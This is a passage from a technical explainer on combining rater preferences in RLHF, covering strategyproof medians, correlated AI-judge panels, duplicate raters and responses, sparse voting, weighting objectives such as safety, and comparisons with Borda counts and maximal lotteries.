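Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method can perform very badly. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must be a dictatorship if at least three outcomes are possible.

They turn an election into an RLHF problem by giving each candidate its own response and each response its own feature. A voter's favourite gets a weight of 1, the second choice gets slightly less than 1, and all the others get almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, which leaves two possibilities:

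1. The method always follows one rater. Suppose that rater's favourite is worthless to the other k − 1 raters, who all share a different favourite that is also the dictator's second choice. The dictator's favourite has an average reward of about 1/k, while the shared favourite has an average of about 1.
2. The method only ever chooses between two fixed responses. If both are nearly worthless to everyone, it loses almost all of the available reward.

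In either case, the method can lose at least (k − 1)/k of the best possible average reward. With ten raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only a tenth of that best average. Randomisation doesn't help. A theorem by Gibbard restricts strategyproof methods that use chance to mixtures of the same two kinds. If each rater has a different favourite and all share the same second choice, picking a rater at random again achieves only about 1/k of the best average.

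This is a worst case, and it depends on a conflict in the example. The model can produce only one response at a time, so more of one feature means less of the others. If the set of outcomes is box-shaped, there is no such conflict.

### Taking a median of fitted weights

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, relies on such a box. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the weight vector that makes a rater's answers most probable.) The method has five steps:

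1. Fit a weight vector to each rater's answers.
2. Surround each estimate with a region that probably contains the weights the rater reported.
3. Collect every coordinate-wise median that results from picking one vector from each region.
4. For each policy the model could follow, find its lowest reward under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

If the fitted weights were exact, the method would be fully strategyproof. When the feasible set is a box, the best policy raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if negative. Raters therefore decide the direction of each feature by majority vote. No rater gains by lying, because those in the majority already get the direction they want and those in the minority cannot change it.

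With a finite number of comparisons, estimation errors can flip the sign of a weight. A rater can sometimes gain by exaggerating, which here means answering more consistently than their real preferences would produce, because a larger apparent weight is less likely to change sign. Suppose there are k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is at most

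constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here κ is small if the rater's comparisons provide information about every policy the model might adopt. Raters cannot influence κ, because it depends on the questions and not on their answers. Halving the limit requires each rater to answer about four times as many questions. The constant can also be large, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward and is about 150 when that reward is 5.

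The paper's hyperrectangle assumption (the box) requires the model to achieve the highest possible average on every feature at once, but in practice making responses more helpful can make them less harmless. A rater can then gain by misreporting. Suppose the available policies form a disc of radius 1 with helpfulness and harmlessness as its axes. The best policy for weights m is the point on the circle in the direction of m. Three raters have the weights (0, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 3), so the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1) and the third rater's reward is 2.83. If this rater reports (1/3, 3), the median becomes (1/3, 1), which has the same direction as their true weights and gives them the highest reward they can get, 3.16. More data would not remove this incentive, because the weights in the example are already exact.

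### Why the median may not approach the best policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how far the chosen policy can fall short of the highest average reward, whether raters are honest or follow a strategy that is always at least as good as any other. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy, the limit is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The √(d/k) term is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the mean of the raters' weights. This difference matters because the mean weights determine which policy has the highest average reward. The appendix assumes that the weight vectors are independent draws from one distribution with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and concludes that the median approaches the mean as more raters join. This does not follow if the distribution is skewed.

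Suppose three raters put weights of 0, 0 and 9 on a feature. The median is 0 and the mean is 3. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't close the gap, because two thirds of them still have a weight of 0. The distribution has no tails beyond 0 and 9, so it satisfies the appendix's assumption. The proof fails when more than half of the raters lie well below the mean. It would work if the distribution were symmetric on each feature, or if its mean and median coincided for some other reason.

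The gap between the mean and the median can reverse the policy. If three raters' weights on a feature are −1, −1 and 9, the median is negative and the mean is positive. If the feature runs from −1 to 1, the median policy chooses −1, for a total reward of −7, when choosing 1 would give 7. When the possible feature values form a box, only the signs matter, so convergence to the best policy requires only that the mean and median have the same sign on every feature. That condition fails when a minority cares intensely about something that most raters mildly oppose.

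The k√(d/n) term grows with the number of raters unless each rater answers many more questions. With 1,000 raters and ten features, it falls below 0.1 only after a billion comparisons per rater, even ignoring the constant. The bound probably overstates how much data is needed. The proof changes one rater's weights at a time and adds up the effects, but the median for a feature cannot change by more than the largest change in any rater's report on that feature.

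The March 2025 version of the paper contains no experiments, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version mentions none. It is therefore unknown how well the method works with real annotators.

### Voting on comparisons instead of features

A follow-up from August 2026 does not need a box of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a weight vector to each rater, use it to predict that rater's vote on each comparison the model will face, and settle each comparison separately. The rule can be a majority vote or any other in which more support for a response never makes it less likely to win. They prove that every rule of this kind is strategyproof, because each rater's total reward is a sum over comparisons and a false vote on any one of them can only help the response the rater likes less.

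This also prevents the problem described earlier, where the coordinate-wise median can reverse a preference that all the raters share. When every rater prefers the same response in a comparison, the rule must choose it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single set of weights can give every rater the same expected reward as voting separately on every comparison, exactly or to any desired accuracy. The model uses these weights to choose responses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and its choice on a given comparison may differ from the vote. This avoids the need for separate votes, which seem impractical when a model constantly meets new prompts. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the trainer knows roughly which comparisons the model will face.

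One rule in this family is a *random dictatorship*, which picks a rater at random for each comparison and follows that rater's choice. It can lose a lot of total reward when preferences differ in strength. If nine raters prefer response x by 1 point and a tenth prefers y by 20, choosing y gives a total reward 11 points higher, but a random dictatorship chooses x 90% of the time and a majority vote always does.

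Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule of this kind if raters answer without random error and the training comparisons match those in deployment. The theorem applies to a model that gives each response about as often as the raters chose it, so it need not conflict with the incentives to misreport described earlier. Trainers usually push the model further towards high reward, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the first section's example, that push turned a two-thirds preference into a 97% preference.

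The researchers tested how much reward is lost under these rules, using data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language-model responses. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators, whose preferences the researchers described with 15 features. Across the four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the highest possible total reward. On the language-model data, it left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total reward. Because the tests used preferences fitted to people's existing choices, they measure the reward lost under a strategyproof rule but not how often people lie.

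### Paying for honest reports

A trainer can also deter misreporting with payments, which do not require a median. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes others. In the table above, the first rater's lie raises their own reward by 1/4 but lowers the second rater's by 1/2, so a charge of 1/2 makes the lie unprofitable.

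The survey also covers peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. This can encourage honest effort when nobody can check a subjective judgement directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A VCG charge requires the trainer to convert rewards into money, and annotators who expect wages may refuse to work under a scheme that can charge them for their opinions.

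## When raters or objectives are not interchangeable

The coordinate-wise, geometric and Tukey medians stay the same if two raters swap reports. This is reasonable when the raters are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the joint distribution of their reports. Knowing who gave which report then adds no information, so there is no statistical reason to give any rater extra weight.

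Exchangeable raters are not always independent. Five copies of one AI judge are exchangeable and should get equal weights, but they provide no more evidence than one copy. An expert and a novice who work separately are independent but not exchangeable. When people disagree about values, equal weights can also be justified on the moral grounds that everyone affected deserves an equal say. That argument is much harder to make for AI judges, and it does not apply to objectives.

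### Judges that share errors

Suppose N judges make errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of γ. The variance of the panel's average error is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)γ)/N, which equals that of an independent panel of size

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)γ).

Afrin and Shihab apply this formula to ensembles of reward models. The effective size cannot exceed 1/γ, however many judges the trainer adds.

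| Judges | Effective size, γ = 0.2 | Effective size, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 |

Acharya and colleagues found that the correlation between their 13 judges' scores averaged 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. But the formula uses the correlation between the judges' errors, and two judges with independent errors still give correlated scores if both can tell good responses from bad ones. For example, if true quality varies as much as each judge's errors do, the scores have a correlation of 0.5 even though the errors are uncorrelated.

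They also recorded whether each judge's scores for each response were within a fixed distance of the reference. This yes-or-no measure is closer to what the formula requires. The correlation between judges on it was 0.45 to 0.53, which gives three judges an effective size of about 1.5.

Correlation also weakens their guarantee for the geometric median. The limit on the error stays the same, but the guaranteed probability that it holds falls from 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2) to 1 − 1/(β²N_eff). Because the margin β must be below one half, the new expression is positive only if N_eff is above 4. With a correlation of 0.45 or more, N_eff stays below 2.3 for a panel of any size, so the guarantee is empty. It is also empty for 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and β = 0.2, because that margin requires an effective size above 25 and theirs is only 4.4. Acharya and colleagues suggest 10 to 30 such judges as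 a case where the guarantee is informative.

For a small panel, a more useful measure is how often most judges fail together. If three judges each fail on 10% of responses and their failures are independent, at least two fail on 2.8% of responses, as calculated earlier. But if some responses are harder to judge than others, failures are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 in a beta-binomial model, which is standard for this kind of problem, at least two of the three judges fail on 8.8% of responses. With an unlimited number of judges, a majority still fails on 7.7%. Adding judges barely helps because the remaining failures come from responses that mislead most judges.

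Two studies from 2026 measured correlated errors by comparing judges' answers with trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for nine independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

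The formula for effective size assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, but the correlations between Kohli's judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore also divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which allows for unequal correlations, and got 2.16. A large gap between the two figures would be a sign that some judges form a cluster.

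*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that AI judges from different providers are not necessarily independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. The errors of strong models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much weaker open-weight models. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

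More independent evidence did not always lead to better decisions, though. On the same benchmark, the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models were right 93.3% of the time. On a safety benchmark, where the strong models were only slightly more accurate than the others, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the strong models 68.0%. Weaker judges are therefore worth adding when they make different errors from the strong ones and are not much less accurate.

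Reweighting the votes helps less than choosing different judges. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and also tried a standard statistical method for estimating each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose the voting rule. They also warn against relying on the average correlation alone, because when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, it can fall while majority decisions get worse.

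### Duplicate raters and duplicate responses

Duplicate raters are the extreme case of correlation, and medians can be more sensitive to them than the mean. In the three-rater example, with A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 6), adding one copy of A moves the mean from (2, 2) to (1.5, 1.5). The geometric median moves from (1.27, 1.27) to (0, 0), because the two copies of A can hold it there against a pull of up to 2 units, and B and C together pull with 1.41. The point (0, 0) also becomes the only Tukey median, and it was already the coordinate-wise median.

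The same happens to the geometric and Tukey medians if the trainer copies B or C instead. For any three raters whose points are not on a line, whichever rater the trainer counts twice determines both medians. In practice, one model can easily enter a panel twice, for example under two product names or with two slightly different prompts. Dividing one vote between the copies restores the original result.

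Model names are a poor guide to which judges are near-duplicates. Hossain and colleagues expected judges from the same model family to share more errors than judges from different families. This was true on one dataset, but on another, same-family judges shared fewer. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, well below the correlation of 1 that exact copies would have. Even so, adding the second judge raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

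Duplicate responses cause a different problem, which weighting the raters cannot fix. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when a dataset contains several nearly identical responses. If every pair of responses gets the same number of comparisons, standard reward fitting ranks responses by their average win rate. Suppose x gets 60% of the votes against both y and z, and y gets 75% against z. The average win rate is 60% for x and 57.5% for y, so x ranks first. If the dataset gains a near-copy of z and the raters' preferences stay the same, x still averages 60%, but y now averages (40 + 75 + 75)/3 = 63.3% and ranks first.

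Procaccia and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. In a test with language models as annotators, near-copies of responses changed the standard reward significantly more than the corrected one. The correction is still needed when taking a median of raters' weight vectors, because repeated responses can distort every rater's fitted weights in the same direction if the features describe preferences imperfectly.

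They also prove that no algorithm given only pooled votes on two responses can always recover the average reward, even with unlimited data. Suppose two raters answer equally often, and together they choose x over y 60% of the time. Both may have a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of x. Or one could have a gap of 10 in favour of x and the other a gap of 1.39 in favour of y, for an average of 4.3 in favour of x. Raising the first rater's gap to 100 would increase the average to about 49 but leave the pooled votes almost unchanged. This is another reason to record who gave each answer.

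### When a sincere minority looks like a fault

Suppose 60% of raters have their ideal point at (6, 0), representing a helpful and unguarded assistant, and 40% have theirs at (0, 6), representing a very cautious one. The table shows each rule's result, first with every rater exactly at one of these points and then with raters normally distributed around them with a standard deviation of 1 on each attribute.

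| Rule | Raters exactly at the two points | Raters spread around the two points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3.6, 2.4) | (3.6, 2.4) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (6, 0) | (5.03, 0.97) |
| Geometric median | (6, 0) | (5.11, 0.89) |
| Tukey median | (6, 0) | About (4.7, 1.3) |

Without variation, all three medians are at the majority's point, and the minority could move from (0, 6) to (0, 60) without affecting them. With variation, the medians move to the side of the majority's cluster that faces the minority, but no further. Minsker's limit on the geometric median's error applies equally to this population and to a panel with 40% faulty judges. The calculation uses only the points, so a rule that resists faulty judges also resists a sincere minority of the same size.

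Under majority voting, (6, 0) is the right answer, because 60% of raters prefer it to any alternative. It is a poor answer if the trainer wanted a compromise, or wanted each group to have influence in proportion to its size. Some of the rules in the next section guarantee such proportional influence. The answer is also unstable when the groups are nearly equal in size, because a few raters then determine which group's point all three medians return.

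Data cleaning can also remove minority opinions before the trainer computes a median. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that standard measures of annotator agreement give projects an incentive to remove those who disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods that identify spammers from their labels. Most spammers' labels had a similar distribution to those of good annotators, so the methods often removed sincere people with minority opinions instead. With most methods, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. Attention checks and time spent on the task are safer grounds for exclusion because they do not depend on an annotator's opinions.

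When the trainer knows which group each annotator belongs to, they can use a statistical model to try to separate group differences from carelessness. *NUTMEG* (2025) does this by estimating a true label for each group and the competence of each annotator. In simulations where the minority had a quarter as much data as the majority, it recovered most of both groups' labels, and its competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81. These estimates were about equally accurate for both groups, whereas a standard model can treat systematic disagreement as low-quality work. But when few minority annotators labelled an item, *NUTMEG* could not reliably distinguish disagreement from spam. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% lowered its accuracy on minority labels by 4.2% on average.

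A trainer can check for this problem by computing a median for each known group and comparing the distance between groups with the spread inside them. If the groups are far apart, one option is to combine their medians by an openly chosen rule. With only two groups, that rule cannot be another geometric median, because every point on the line segment between the two medians would tie. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe methods that give each group its own weights on the objectives and look for a consensus across groups. They also describe keeping several reward functions so the system can offer more than one response when preferences legitimately differ.

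The same difficulty arises in distributed learning. Acharya and colleagues trace the use of coordinate-wise medians to combine training gradients from many computers to work published in 2018. The method works well when the computers hold similar data. But if only 10% of them hold text in a rare language, and only their gradients are non-zero for the parameters that handle it, the median gradient for those parameters is zero at every step. The model then never learns the language, even though every computer reports its gradients correctly. If the gradients were averaged instead, the model would learn it slowly.

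Averaging the gradients in small random groups before taking the median can help. In groups of seven, 52% of the groups contain at least one computer with the rare language, so the median is no longer zero. But if 10% of the computers were faulty, 52% of the groups would also contain at least one faulty computer, which could corrupt the result. Grouping therefore gives honest minorities influence only by weakening the protection against faulty computers.

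### When raters see different items

Human annotators rarely rate every response, so each response's median comes from a different panel. A response scored by three harsh raters can get a lower median than a worse response scored by three lenient ones. Each rater's vector of scores across all the responses is also missing most of its coordinates. The ordinary geometric and Tukey medians need every coordinate, so they can't be used, but the coordinate-wise median can still be computed from whatever scores each response has.

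The median can lose its protection against bad raters when few people rate an item. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that if no honest rater has scored an item, one malicious rater can set its median score to anything. The breakdown point of one half applies to each item's raters separately, so even if 99% of all raters are honest, the other 1% can control sparsely rated items.

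Their *quadratically regularised median* limits each rater's influence on every item. It is the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + … + |z − xₙ|,

where x₁, …, xₙ are the scores that the item received. The first term pulls the result towards a default of zero with a force that grows as z moves away. One rater can change the result by at most L, and F raters by at most F × L. With L = 0.1, a lone rater who reports 1,000 moves the score to 0.1. The cost is that honest raters also need numbers. If ten honest raters all report 5, the result is only 1, and it takes 50 of them to reach 5.

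When raters use different scales, their scores need a separate correction. In an example by Allouah and colleagues, the true values of four items are −2, −1, 1 and 2. One rater scores the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and another scores the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 does not work. The third item would get a 1 from the first rater only because that rater never saw the fourth.

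Their algorithm, Mehestan, compares raters on items they have both scored. Both raters scored the second and third items, and the gap between those scores is 2 for the first rater and 4 for the second. Halving the second rater's scores and then subtracting 2 makes the two raters agree on both items. The combined scores are then −3, −2, 0 and 1, which are the true values minus 1. Mehestan makes these comparisons for all pairs of raters with enough items in common, limits how much any one rater can affect the common scale, and then takes the regularised median of each item's scores.

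The guarantee needs a lot of data. For the four items in the example, with L = 0.1, the theorem requires more than 1,280 raters per item. Every pair of raters must also have at least two items in common to which each rater gave different scores. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true values well once raters had scored enough items. When they had scored very few, stretching each rater's scores separately worked better, because too few raters could be compared. A trainer can avoid much of this difficulty by having all annotators score a small common set of responses.

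Tournesol, a platform on which volunteers compare YouTube videos, uses a version of this approach. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, report that more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so each video appeared in only about 11 comparisons on average. To limit the influence of fake accounts, the platform assigns users trust based on verified email addresses and vouching by other users. For each video, it caps the combined extra voting weight of users without enough trust at 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If no trusted user has compared a video, any number of fake accounts can together move its score in the final aggregation by at most 0.2, or about 20 points on the displayed scale from −100 to 100.

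Tournesol also uses the 20% quantile instead of the median, to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over those that divide opinion. If 60% of a large population like a video and 40% dislike it, the median reflects the majority's view, while the 20% quantile reflects the minority's. A sizeable minority can therefore hold down a score but not raise one.

### Objectives that should not have equal votes

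Objectives are even less interchangeable than people, because whoever writes the rubric decides how many there are. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are three voters in the space of weight vectors, the geometric median weights them equally. If the designer then splits helpfulness into relevance, completeness and following instructions, and these sub-scores almost always agree, helpfulness has three of the five votes. All three main medians then put the whole weight on helpfulness and none on honesty or harmlessness, while the mean still gives each of those a fifth. The geometric and Tukey medians would do the same if helpfulness were split only in two.

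A high correlation between sub-scores is a warning sign, and the simplest remedy is to have them share one vote. But correlation alone is not enough to justify this, because two objectives can agree on most ordinary responses and still protect different interests in the rare cases where they conflict.

A safety requirement may be a constraint rather than a vote. If harmlessness is one voter among several, enough helpfulness votes can override it. Giving it more than half the weight prevents this, but then it determines the result even when every response is safe. No fixed weight expresses the rule "be as helpful as possible, provided the response is safe". A trainer who wants this rule should exclude unsafe responses first and use a median only to choose among the rest. The trainer still has to combine raters' opinions on what is safe, and a low quantile of their harmlessness scores is more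 cautious than the median because it lets a minority of raters block a response.

Learning the weights from data can further reduce the influence of safety. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a model to predict preferences from the scores of ten AI judges, each with its own criterion. The preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a professor and a child. The learned combination explained about 58% of the variation in preferences, compared with 50% for a plain average. The harmlessness judge was among the least important, along with the judges for honesty and depth of explanation. One likely reason is that most everyday responses are harmless, so the harmlessness score rarely helps predict preferences. The measure of importance also reflects statistical significance, not effect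 size. Either way, weights that predict ordinary preferences well may be wrong for the few prompts where safety matters most.

### Weighted medians and where the weights come from

All three medians can be weighted. The weighted coordinate-wise median has at most half the total weight above it and at most half below it on each attribute. The weighted geometric median minimises the sum of each rater's weight times the distance to that rater. A weighted Tukey median uses the total weight of the raters in each halfspace instead of the number of raters. Giving a rater a weight of 2 has the same effect as adding a copy of that rater.

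The result does not change in proportion to the weights. The table shows the result in the three-rater example as A's weight changes and B and C keep a weight of 1. It lists only one coordinate for each result because the two are equal.

| A's weight | A's share of the total | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| 1.2 | 38% | 1.88 | 0.75 |
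| 1.42 or more | 42% or more | 1.75 or less | 0 |

With about 41% of the weight, A already determines the geometric median. A trainer who gives A 45% of the weight, wanting it to be important but not decisive, would therefore make it decisive, and should check the result at several nearby weights.

Weights can correct a panel that does not match the population. Suppose 80 of 100 raters come from one region and 20 from another, but the trainer wants the regions to count equally. Each rater from the first region then gets a weight of 0.625 and each from the second a weight of 2.5. The weighted average is only as precise as an average of 64 equally weighted raters. The 20 raters from the second region also hold half the total weight, so faulty ratings from them alone can move the median arbitrarily far.

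A trainer can also weight raters by reliability, measured by testing each rater on examples with trusted answers. This makes sense only for questions that have a correct answer, and accuracy on them doesn't show whose values should count for more.

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set weights without a test. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They then measured the entropy H of each rule's ratings, which is high when the possible scores occur about equally often. The higher a rule's entropy, the less accurately its ratings identified the response people preferred (correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets). The method therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to exp(−Hₖ/τ), where τ is 2 by default. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five scores has an entropy of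 1.61 and a factor of 0.45. One whose ratings are 90% one score and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33 and a factor of 0.85, so it gets almost twice the weight.

A rule can have low entropy and still be uninformative. One that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and so gets the largest weight. This does little harm in *ENCORE*, which uses the weights in a sum, because adding a constant to every reward changes no ranking. In a weighted median it could do serious harm, since a rule with enough weight would pull every response towards the same score. High entropy can also be a good sign, because a rule that ranks responses perfectly and spreads them evenly over the scale has the highest possible entropy. The theorem offered in support of the method assumes that a high-entropy rule does not score better responses higher, but that assumption needs checking. The correlations come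 from ten rules on two safety datasets, so a trainer with other objectives should first confirm the pattern on trusted examples, and could then weight each objective by its measured accuracy instead of by its entropy.

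## How medians compare with other aggregation rules

Changing the raters' weights does not change the aggregation rule, which determines what counts as a good compromise. The main alternatives to a median are designed for different goals and require different information.

| Rule | Goal | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of weight vectors | Highest total reward | Every rater's weights, on a common scale |
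| Standard RLHF | High average win rate | Pooled comparisons |
| Maximal lottery | Majority support | Pooled comparisons that cover every pair |
| Worst-off rule, such as MaxMin-RLHF | The best result for the least satisfied rater | Every rater's or group's reward, on a common scale |
| Angular mean | Influence in proportion to numbers | The direction of every rater's weight vector |
| Several reward models | Each user's own preferences | A way to match users to models |
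| Geometric median | Small total distance, with limited influence for each rater | Every rater's point, in common units |
| Tukey median | The smallest possible united opposition | Every rater's point |

### The mean and total reward

When rewards are linear, the response that scores highest under the raters' mean weights has the highest total reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a model chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, scaling up the mean weights brings the total reward arbitrarily close to the maximum.

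No median has this property, as the example with weights of −1, −1 and 9 showed, but the mean's advantage depends on the raters' weights being on a common scale. In the mean, a rater whose weight vector is ten times as long as another's counts ten times as much, whether that rater cares more, exaggerates or has a badly fitted vector. The mean is the better choice when the trainer trusts the vectors' lengths and wants the highest total.

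### Standard RLHF and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard RLHF, which fits a reward to pooled comparisons, ranks responses by their Borda count rather than by this mean. A response's Borda count here is its average win rate against all responses. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score.

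At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate for x is the average of its Bradley–Terry probabilities against all responses. This average rises with r(x), so a response with a higher reward also has a higher actual win rate. Adding a standard penalty for large rewards does not change the ranking.

If raters answer without random error, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. Averaging percentiles limits each rater's influence, as the geometric median does, but it discards most of the information about how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit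 of value from that information and 20% gain 10. Including it would add a net 120 units per 100 users, but users would vote against it 80 to 20. The median of the users' values is a loss of 1, so replacing RLHF with a median would still exclude the information.

Borda and the average agree when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, provided that distribution meets mild conditions. They can disagree even when, for every pair of responses, a majority prefers the one with the higher average value.

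A Borda winner can also lack majority support. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give the example of five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, while three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins with 7 Borda points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner to blue, by three votes to two.

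### Maximal lotteries and majority support

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose choosing responses at random, with probabilities given by a *maximal lottery*. Let M(x, y) be the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses for which the average of M(x, y), with x drawn from the distribution, is at least zero for every y. One always exists because it is an optimal strategy in a symmetric game in which two players each pick a response, and the player whose response more raters prefer wins by that margin.

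The lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and spreads its probability over several responses if there is a cycle. In the earlier cycle among (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 0), it gives each outcome a probability of one third. Against any alternative on the list, at least half the raters on average prefer the lottery's choice, counting ties as half. For any fixed choice from this list, there is an alternative against which its support is at most one third.

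The guarantee holds only on average, because two thirds of the raters still oppose whichever outcome the lottery draws. Also, if 51% of raters prefer one response to every other, the lottery always picks that response, and the other 49% have no influence.

Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery by training the model to win comparisons against the strongest competing model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a method of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons per experiment. In the colour example, standard RLHF produced red almost every time and the lottery method produced blue. After the researchers removed green, both methods produced blue. With three people whose preferences formed a cycle, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF produced a single arbitrary colour.

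A lottery does not use features, ideal points or distances, so adding dimensions does not weaken it. It is a strong alternative to the Tukey median when the trainer wants majority support and can accept random variation in the answers.

### How much average welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average welfare is lost by learning from comparisons. In their model, each rater values each response between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with a Bradley–Terry probability based on β times the difference in value. A high β means raters answer consistently. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

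Maximal lotteries have a distortion of exactly β/(4p − 2), where p is the chance that a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0. The proof starts from the lottery getting at least half the votes against the response with the highest average value. Win rates are not proportional to differences in average value, but the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve lies between two straight lines, and the ratio of their slopes bounds the distortion. The proof for Borda uses these lines twice, so its upper bound is the square of that ratio.

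| β | Chance of choosing value 1 over value 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda always has higher distortion than maximal lotteries when there are at least three responses, and its distortion is at least about β for large β.

No method can guarantee a lower distortion than maximal lotteries if each rater answers only one comparison. For example, suppose β = 5, 20% of raters value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every comparison splits almost evenly, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The pooled data therefore doesn't show that a is special, even though its average value is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. More comparisons per rater could reveal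 the pattern, but the limit still applies to any rule that rarely chooses a response that loses every head-to-head vote.

Medians can do much worse on this measure, even when the trainer knows every rater's values exactly. Suppose 51 raters value x at 0 and y at 0.01, while 49 value x at 1 and y at 0. More than half the raters share one point, so all three main medians equal that point and rank y above x. But y has an average value of only 0.0051, while x has an average of 0.49, about 96 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as the majority's preference gets weaker. A vote with β = 5 avoids this loss because the 51 raters, who only slightly prefer y, split almost evenly, and x wins with about 74% of the votes.

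This advantage depends on random answers reflecting weak preferences. A rater who has strong preferences but answers carelessly would also split evenly and lose influence, and a strategic rater can gain influence by exaggerating. The measure also assumes that one rater's value of 1 means the same as another's, an assumption that a trainer who counts raters is trying to avoid.

Standard RLHF does worst when training must keep the model close to its starting behaviour. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three responses and β = 5, in which 97% of raters value a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Against c, response a wins 3.2% of the time and b wins 3.6%, so if nearly all the comparisons involve c, the fitted reward ranks b above a. This causes no harm if the model can learn to produce c, which has the highest reward. But if the model almost never produces c at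 the start and training cannot move it far, RLHF favours b, whose average value is 0.03, over a, whose average is 0.194. In a similar example with β = 10, RLHF's average value is about 500 times lower than it could be.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with β, and that it is unbounded even at a fixed β for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Nash learning's distortion stays at the value in the table for any starting model, because the method compares its model only with others that are equally close to the starting one.

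### Protecting the worst-off rater

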